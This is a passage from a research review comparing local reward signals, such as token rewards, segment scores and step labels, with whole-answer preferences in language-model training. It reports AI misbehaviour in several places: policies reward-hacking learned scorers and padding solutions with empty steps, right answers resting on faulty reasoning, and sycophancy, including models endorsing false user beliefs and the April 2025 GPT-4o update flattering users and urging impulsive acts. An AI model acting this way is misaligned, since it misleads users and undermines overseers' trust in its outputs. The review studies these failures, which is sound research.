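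The calculation requires the best policy for the true reward, which DPO training only approximates. In the earlier example, a single comparison between the carbon dioxide answer and the oxygen-first answer makes DPO raise the probability of every token in the preferred answer, including "Carbon". The ratios identify the error only if the model has learned from other comparisons that such errors make an answer less likely to be preferred.

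In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) use these ratios in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization. They first train a model with DPO and freeze it. The policy then writes new answers, and PPO trains it using the frozen model's log-probability ratio as the reward for each token, along with the usual KL penalty. The advantage over DPO alone is that the policy gets token rewards on its own new answers. But if the same $\beta$ multiplies the reward and the penalty, and there is no other reward, the best possible policy is the DPO model itself. To go beyond it, developers have to weight the reward more heavily than the penalty or add another source of reward. Chen and colleagues object that the method inherits the limitations of DPO's preference model and adds another stage to training.

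The ratios may also become less informative when developers use low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory by training only a small add-on to the model. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, argues that a model trained this way stays so close to its starting model that token weights based on the difference between the two models' log-probabilities can become almost uniform or concentrate on a few unimportant positions. The argument concerns weights rescaled within each answer, and Lafuente-Mercado tested it in a small study of mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reinforced Token Optimization doesn't require that rescaling, so the problem may be less serious there.

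### Learning segment scores from comparisons alone

Yin and colleagues' segment scorer learns directly from comparisons, with each answer's average segment score in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w} r_j^{w}-\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{j=1}^{N_l} r_j^{l}\right)$$

where $r_j^{w}$ and $r_j^{l}$ are the segment scores in the preferred and rejected answers, and $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the numbers of segments. Nobody tells the scorer which segment was responsible for the choice. It has to learn this from the way similar segments recur in preferred and rejected answers.

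Suppose annotators compare the gas answer with a corrected version that names argon, and fitting the data requires the two answers' average scores to differ by 0.5. Each answer has four sentences, so the totals must differ by 2. The scorer could give 1 to the third sentence of the corrected answer, which names argon, and −1 to the third sentence of the original, which names carbon dioxide, with the other scores matching between the answers. But the scorer also uses the earlier text when it scores a segment, so it could get the same loss by giving both third sentences 0 and putting the 1 and −1 on the fourth sentence, which is identical in the two answers.

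The first solution may be easier for a neural network to learn across thousands of prompts, because the evidence of the error is in the third sentence. The loss does not require this solution, though. If the network learns the second one, PPO still receives the right total reward, but the penalty comes a sentence late and falls on a true statement.

### Errors that a model marks

A model can also mark errors, much as an annotator would. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses xCOMET, a model that finds the passages with errors in a translation and rates each error as minor, major or critical. Every token in a marked passage gets the number assigned to that severity, and PPO trains the translation system on these rewards.

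xCOMET learned to find errors from translations in which people had marked them. The method therefore doesn't show that comparisons are enough. It shows that developers can reuse old human marks on new text, as Wu and colleagues did with their classifiers.

Both the marks and the numbers assigned to them affected the results. The table gives results for English-to-French translation with NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter system. COMET-22 is an automatic quality score, where higher is better.

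| Rewards | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | – | – | – | 86.0 |
| Error or no error | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| Standard severity weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| The researchers' weights | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |
| Their weights, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |

Only one set of severity weights gave better results than fine-tuning. Ramos and colleagues credit its gradual steps between severities, but the reversed weights in the last row also have gradual steps and rank the severities in the same order. An obvious difference is the zero point. The successful weights are all positive, even for critical errors, so a longer translation earns more, while the reversed weights favour short ones. The researchers say PPO's limit on each update helps control length bias, but they did not test weights with the same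 gaps and a different zero point.

This is also the only experiment in this group with human judges. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations from 0 to 100. Their average scores were 66.9 and 56.1 for the system trained on token rewards, and 66.8 and 57.6 for the one trained on xCOMET's score for the whole text. The translators saw essentially no difference, although the COMET-22 score was higher with token rewards (88.3 versus 87.2). On newer and often longer texts, with a stronger 7-billion-parameter system, Tower, human scores were 2.3 points higher with token rewards. The advantage was larger for long texts, which fits the idea that location matters little when the output is only a sentence or two.

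### Turning critiques into token signals

A written critique can describe both an error and its correction, but training still requires connecting the critique to particular tokens. *Text2Grad* (2025) links phrases in the critique to the passages they concern. A reward model learns to write critiques and assign rewards to those passages, and the policy is trained on these rewards.

Self-distillation makes the link without explicit marks. The model reads the critique and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. The difference from the original probability becomes the signal:

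$$\Delta_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\text{critique},y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the critique of the gas answer points out that argon is the third most common gas, and this lowers the probability of "Carbon" from 60 to 5 percent. The signal for "Carbon" is then $\log(0.05/0.6)\approx-2.5$. After "Carbon", "dioxide" is still almost certain, so its signal is near zero. Training the model to match, without the critique, all the probabilities it gave with the critique also raises the probability of "Argon", which a negative signal on "Carbon" cannot do by itself.

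In 2026, Hu and colleagues described a related method, FACTOR, for training agents that act over several turns. It uses these differences in probability to divide the credit for each action among that action's tokens.

The quality of the signal depends on both the critique and the model's response to it. If the critique wrongly names neon, a model that follows instructions readily will move probability to "Neon". A critique written by a person is a form of local human feedback, since it identifies a passage and a reason. If a model wrote the critique, the method depends on that model's ability to find errors, and comparisons from annotators contribute nothing to that step.

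### Many local rewards fit the same comparisons

Attention, Shapley values and log-probability ratios can give very different rewards to the same tokens, even when the comparisons and the total score are the same. Let $r_t$ be any set of token rewards and $g$ any function of the text so far that is zero for the bare prompt and for every complete answer. The rewards

$$r'_t=r_t+g(s_{t+1})-g(s_t)$$

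have the same total for every answer, because the added terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. They therefore predict the same choices between whole answers. If one chooses $g$ so that it rises by 1 at the carbon dioxide sentence and falls by 1 at the sentence that follows, the false sentence earns 1 more and the true one 1 less. No number of comparisons between complete answers could show that this was wrong.

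An example from Cao and colleagues shows the same ambiguity in practice. GPT-2 continued a film review with a sentence saying that some scenes were disturbing to sit through but contributed to "a deeply powerful and moving story". The attention method gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the earlier words. The Shapley method gave the largest reward to "moving" and negative rewards to parts of the phrase about disturbing scenes. Most readers would find the Shapley method's division more sensible. Yet in Chan and colleagues' version of this task, training with the attention method did better than training with the ordinary reward, so a method can raise the reward without crediting the words that people would highlight.

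Hu and colleagues' shuffling test comes closer to showing that a method finds the right tokens, but it establishes only that the positions help raise the judges' ratings. In the printed examples, the method put extra weight on "water" in an answer that listed rainforest rainfall under "Tap water", and on "Google" in one that named a search engine without enough evidence. An annotator might well mark both. But in an answer that corrected "Greek Empire" with "or more accurately, Ancient Greece", the method put a very high weight on "accurately", while a person would more likely mark the correction itself. The paper shows only four excerpts.

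No one appears to have published a study that infers local rewards from comparisons and then checks them against passages people have highlighted. Such a study could use Wu and colleagues' data, in which the same group of workers marked errors and compared whole answers. Researchers could train a reward model on the comparisons alone, divide its scores among sentences, and take answers in which workers had marked exactly one false sentence. They could then count how often that sentence had the lowest inferred reward. In four-sentence answers, guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. A second annotator's marks would show how much agreement is reasonable to expect.

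A poor match could have two causes. The method may have put the penalty in the wrong place, or the comparisons may not reflect the error because annotators overlooked it, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers often did. To tell these apart, researchers could first check whether the reward model scores the whole answer higher after someone corrects the marked sentence. If it does, the reward model already penalizes the error, and the method only has to assign that penalty to the right sentence.

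Some disagreement between the inferred rewards and human highlights would also be harmless. A person would probably mark all of the false statement "Carbon dioxide comes third", while the log-probability ratio puts nearly the whole penalty on the first word, where the policy could still have avoided the error. A fair test should therefore compare sentences rather than exact tokens. It should also train otherwise identical policies on the inferred rewards and on the human highlights to see which differences matter.

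## Experiments with human labels on steps of reasoning

In mathematics, researchers have checked a model's local scores against human labels, which appears not to have been done for prose. Worked solutions divide naturally into steps that people can mark right or wrong, and software can check the final answer. People have also labeled far more reasoning steps than passages of prose, with about 800,000 step labels in the largest collection described here.

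### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. They measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among correctly answered problems, the share whose solution contained at least one step that people judged to be wrong.

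In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

In the table, "final answers" means the policy started from five worked examples and then learned to imitate its own solutions that reached the correct answer. "Written solutions" means it learned to imitate about 7,000 solutions written by people. Each policy then wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

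| Policy trained on | Solution picked by | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

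With a majority vote, both kinds of training produced almost the same share of wrong answers, but right answers rested on faulty reasoning much more often when the policy had learned from final answers alone. The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy. The 19.8 percent is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9 percent if both raters had to find an error and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

This contrast is between final answers and complete written solutions, which contain much more than step labels do. The last two rows better isolate the effect of the labels. Annotators compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mark were labeled correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect. Replacing the reward model trained on final answers with one trained on these labels lowered the rate of faulty reasoning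 from 4.4 to 3.5 percent, a difference of about two of the 200 solutions that people checked for each model.

Uesato and colleagues also used both reward models to train the policy further. They had it generate many candidates, picked the highest-scoring ones and trained it to imitate them. They selected among candidates for each step with the step-label reward model and among whole solutions with the other. The step labels brought no advantage here either. The final answer was wrong 12.9 percent of the time with step labels and 12.7 percent without, and the reasoning behind right answers was faulty 3.8 percent of the time with them and 3.4 percent without. When the policy generated only one solution per problem, it got 34.4 percent wrong after training with step labels and 31.2 percent wrong without them.

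However, the two reward models had very different amounts of data. People had labelled only 1,560 solutions, while software could check the final answers of as many solutions as the researchers wanted to sample. The researchers also started the step-label model from the parameters of the final-answer model.

The reward model trained on final answers had also learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. The result resembles the theoretical finding that step rewards can be recovered from totals when the data has good coverage. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right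 answer.

### 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4 before any training on human feedback), harder competition problems and much more labelling. People labelled about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI released the labels as the PRM800K dataset.

Labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also made progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. If nobody can check the final answer, labelers already have to look for a mistake to judge a whole solution, so marking the first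 one takes little extra work.

The researchers mostly showed people solutions that their current reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong answer. Each of these contained at least one step that the reward model had misjudged. In a simulation, each label on solutions chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score a solution. Lightman and colleagues used the scores to pick one solution from up to 1,860 that the same fixed model had written for each problem, and did not train that model by reinforcement learning. The selected solutions were right on 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, well above the rate for a reward model trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the reward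 model trained on steps picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the one trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a second experiment with smaller models and matched data. The large step-trained reward model replaced the human labelers and labeled the same solutions in two ways. For local labels, it marked each step up to the first mistake. For whole-solution labels, it marked a solution correct only if it found no mistake in any step. A third set of labels came from checking the final answer.

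Labels on individual steps gave the best reward model at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large model did better than final-answer checks, which reward solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

Of the experiments covered so far, this one best isolates the effect of showing where a mistake is. The same labeller marked the same solutions in both conditions, and the step labels differed from the whole-solution labels only in giving the mistake's position. However, the experiment tests only whether location helps a reward model learn to recognise errors, not whether it helps a policy learn. The labeller was also a model, whose labels would be more consistent than people's.

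Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to scale. In Lightman and colleagues' data, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of final-answer labels, and step labels worked better than final-answer labels as the number of step labels grew.

Selection is also a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning. Picking the best of $N$ samples moves the output away from the original model by a KL divergence of at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 6.5 for 1,860 samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a policy could have exploited this reward model's mistakes. For example, the reward model missed an error in a solution to a problem where Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag and Bob moves one back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution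 included only five ways to return a ball of the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob then has two balls of that colour to choose from.

### Steps that use tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) extended step labels to tasks in which a model calls tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a stock-price service. Annotators worked through 485 tasks alongside a model. At each step, they judged the model's stated thought, its choice of tool and the input it gave the tool. If anything was wrong, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version.

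A step counted as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer. This standard is looser than mathematical correctness, since a sensible search query can find nothing. The labels were also hard for the models of the time to reproduce. When asked to choose between a faulty step and its human correction, the best of 16 models chose the correction 80 percent of the time, and most chose it 60 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

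Nath and colleagues report that reward models trained on steps were better than those trained on outcomes at ranking a correct attempt first, by 19 percent when a base model wrote the attempts and by 11 percent when a fine-tuned model did. A language model made the step labels for training, and the human labels served only as the benchmark. The reward models were again used to rank finished attempts, not to train a policy.

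### Why DeepSeek rewarded only checkable results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of the best-known reasoning models trained on automatically checkable answers and explains why its developers did not score individual reasoning steps. The first stage, which produced a model called R1-Zero, used a reward with two parts. One part checked the final answer against the known one or ran the program against test cases, and the other checked that the reasoning appeared between the right tags. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

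DeepSeek's stated reason for not using learned reward models is that policies learn to exploit them, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up would take a lot of computing and complicate the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early in the project and dropped them. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a policy can learn to write incorrect steps that the scorer rates as correct.

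Only the difficulty of defining and judging steps is specific to local feedback. The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned reward model, and DeepSeek also raised it against scores for whole outputs. For general requests such as writing, which no rule can check, DeepSeek did use a reward model trained on comparisons, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer training against it could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports using rules instead of learned reward models where rules exist, but provides little evidence about which kind of human judgement to collect where they don't.

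As with Tyrion's masks, rewarding only the final answer did not make the reasoning steps acceptable to people. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow, and it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### Empty steps and the weakest step

Adding up step scores rewards padding, as adding up sentence scores does in prose, and an empty step is almost never wrong. Suppose a scorer gives each step its probability of being correct, and an empty step such as "Let us consider the problem carefully" gets 0.99. The table compares a correct four-step solution with a flawed one, the same flawed solution after three empty opening steps, and ten empty steps that never reach an answer.

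| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.65 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 3.05 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| Flawed, with three empty steps | 0.99 three times, then as above | 6.02 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Ten empty steps only | 0.99 ten times | 9.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong solution easily beats the correct one.

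Lightman and colleagues saw something similar without any reinforcement learning. Early in their data collection, people labelled several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress.

Cheng and colleagues used the minimum to remove this incentive, and training can still reward each step separately under it. Each step earns the change it makes to the lowest score so far, which starts at 1. The flawed solution's steps then earn −0.05, −0.05, −0.6 and 0, which add up to −0.7, the minimum of 0.3 less the starting value of 1. Most of the penalty falls on the step that contains the error, and an empty step earns nothing.

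Taking the minimum has weaknesses too. If the scorer wrongly rejects one good step, that step's low score becomes the reward for the whole solution. The ten empty steps in the last row also get 0.99, more than the correct solution, so a developer would still need to reward reaching the right answer.

Whether step scores are multiplied or reduced to their minimum makes little difference when selecting among solutions from a fixed model, because the model doesn't learn to write empty steps. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2 percent of 500 problems right with the product and 77.6 percent with the minimum, a difference of three problems. We can't infer from this result how the two rules would compare in reinforcement learning.

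### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Much of the research on step scorers now avoids human labels because they are expensive. A common substitute is to sample many continuations from a step and count how often they reach the right answer. This measures whether the model can still solve the problem from that step, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a model to label steps of reasoning without any step labels to learn from. The model reads a problem and someone else's solution, thinks in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The model's step labels never affect the reward, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage,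 so training reinforces whatever thinking and labelling came with a correct verdict.

The researchers tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is high only if a model does both well.

| Model | Training for checking steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
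| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Sampled continuations | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcomes of 3,200 solutions | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcomes of 3,200 solutions | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |

The gap between 56.5 and 85.2 doesn't show that training on outcomes teaches step-checking better than training on human labels, because the models differ. Even before any training for this task, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored higher than the model trained on human labels. The PRM800K model also gives its scores directly, without writing out its reasoning first. This matters because when Fan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their own method, the gain from training fell from 13.9 points to 0.7. A fair comparison would train the same thinking model on human step labels.

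The researchers support the result with an inequality:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the amount of information that the written thinking $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model's initial reading $R$ of the solution contains. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ before thinking, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verdict's error rate $P_e$, and $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which steps were correct. If both outcomes are equally likely before thinking (1 bit), the verdict is wrong 10 percent of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels determine the outcome (0 bits), the thinking must contain at least 0.53 bits about the step labels.

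That guarantee is weak because the bound can never exceed 1 bit, since the outcome has only two values, while identifying the first wrong step in a ten-step solution, or saying that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. Thinking that established only that the solution contained an error would satisfy the inequality. The evidence that training helped models locate errors is therefore the benchmark result, but training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its step-checking peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut to the verdict.

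Better step-checking also did little to improve how the model selected solutions. When the thinking model picked one of eight solutions, it chose a right answer 72.8 percent of the time before training and 73.3 percent after, although its F1 score had risen by 25 points. The best possible choices would have been right 78.1 percent of the time.

Gains were smaller on tasks with tools. Average accuracy at finding the first bad step rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, from starting values between 41 and 44 percent. Fan and colleagues point out that models often fail such tasks because they leave out an action or gather too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

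### From steps to passages of prose

Prose has the same trouble with omissions, and it differs from mathematics in other ways that limit how far these results carry over. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on the first mistake in a calculation 92 percent of the time, although the researchers had already removed the least consistent annotators. When the final answer was right and any error was subtle, agreement on whether the reasoning was sound had a kappa of only 0.34. Annotators of prose have no wrong final answer to alert them to an error, and many of their highlights record taste, so two readers can disagree about a phrase without either being mistaken.

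Errors in prose also depend less on each other than errors in a calculation do. After a wrong step, the rest of a calculation is usually worthless, so labelers can stop there, and it is fair to judge a solution by its weakest step. In the gas answer, the sentence after the false one is still true, so an annotator has to read to the end. A reward equal to the worst sentence's score would penalize a long, useful answer with one error as harshly as an answer that was false throughout.

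The bigger obstacle is that prose has no check on the outcome. Fan and colleagues' method needs outcomes that depend closely on which steps are correct. For prose, the nearest thing to an outcome is a person's overall preference, and factual errors had only a small effect on overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' study. Training a model to predict such preferences would therefore do less to teach it to check each statement. Uesato and colleagues raise a related concern that, outside mathematics, a bad step can improve the result, for instance when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report.

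Among highlights on prose, those that mark factual errors are the most similar to step labels, because a claim can be checked against a source much as a step can be checked against the rules of algebra. Experiments with step labels are therefore better evidence about Wu and colleagues' factual category than about highlights that mark a passage as dull, abrupt or charming.

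## Evidence from deployed models and developers' data collection

Most of the models in these experiments are smaller than the commercial assistants people use every day. Developers have relied heavily on judgements of whole outputs to train those assistants, which are known to write too much and to agree with or flatter users too readily.

Whether highlights would help depends on why people favour flattering answers. If people like such an answer for its other qualities, highlights could separate the flattering sentence from the useful ones. If they like it for the flattery, they would highlight that sentence with approval, and training on the highlights would reinforce flattery more precisely than training on comparisons does.

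### Long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by their upvotes, and RLCD contains pairs of dialogues that a language model wrote to be better or worse. After training with PPO, the researchers compared outputs of similar length to see how much of the reward gain remained.

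| Preferences | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the starting model, with language models as judges. The length reward depends only on an answer's length and is highest at a target length. It worked about as well as the learned reward, and the judges' liking for long text does not fully explain why. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. Without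 the penalty, the policy's win rate on WebGPT dropped to 53 percent.

The preferences in all three datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little except length from these comparisons, though balancing may also have left it with less training data.

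This looks more like a failure to learn from noisy judgements than a strong human preference for long answers, so highlights might have helped. Training on Wu and colleagues' error marks did limit irrelevant and repetitive text, but only when it included the relevance reward.

Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models chose a correct solution to a grade-school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. DeBERTa, an older model, was right 83.7 percent of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5 percent when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, was right 56.2 percent of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 81.2 percent when it was concise. Scoring whole answers evidently doesn't force a reward model to prefer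 long ones, at least in mathematics.

People's votes also seem to depend less on length than model judges' verdicts do. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from different models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that correcting AlpacaEval's model-judged win rates for length raised their agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

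Some released assistants are much wordier than others. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a short reply, such as a question about the capital of Australia. They counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer, and the median excess varied about tenfold between models. Their benchmark doesn't test why. Preference training is one possible cause, but they also cite evidence that models write more when they are uncertain.

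### Agreement in preference data

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, typically by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user challenged its answer.

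"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, which were then used to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

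A small preference can still have a large effect once training optimizes against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect for the best KL-penalized policy. Suppose the starting model endorses a false claim with probability $p$. In the notation used for the KL penalty earlier, training changes that probability by

$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

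where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that endorse the claim and $m_0$ the average over answers that don't. If people choose the endorsing answer 55 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.2. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 0.2 more than every correction, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that endorsed the claim 20 percent of the time before training would then do so 65 percent of the time. One that did so 1 percent of the time would reach 7 percent, and one that never did would not change.

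But users are often right, so agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

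| Claims | Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement is stronger when the user is right. A reward model could still learn from such data that agreement is good in general, and highlights on false statements would help correct that. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement even more strongly on invalid moral claims, and some of them would presumably have highlighted the passages that agreed with the user as good.

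The researchers didn't train any models on these preferences, so "weak" describes the labels, not the effect of training on them. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, an equally strong preference for answers that endorse false claims would matter a great deal.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the format is at fault, because asking which answer is better forces annotators to reduce a complicated judgement to one choice. According to the paper, agreement with the user still influences that choice, and more data can't fix the problem. Community Alignment is evidence against the strong version of this claim. Its annotators, from five countries, also compared whole answers, but they showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Who the annotators are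 and what they are asked to judge seem to matter at least as much as the format.

People can also endorse a falsehood because it convinces them. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a helpful one that corrected them. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so flattery can't explain their choices. Asking workers to highlight errors wouldn't have helped much either if they didn't recognise the statement as false.

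The preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the preference model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time.

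### Agreement before any preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and ELEPHANT measures how often it validates users or accepts their framing when they ask for advice.

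| Test | Model | Pretrained only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
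| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. A later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards produced the largest increase after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez test.

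These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the smaller models may have learned sycophancy from them. The preference pairs in this study also may not reflect human preferences. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The three models' training data is open, so their preference pairs probably came mostly from other models.

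The study shows that imitation alone can make a model sycophantic. Changing the format of later feedback would then help only if the new format penalized sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about Claude 2, arguing that a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during training, but Claude 2's preference model did not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

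On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model's responses flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

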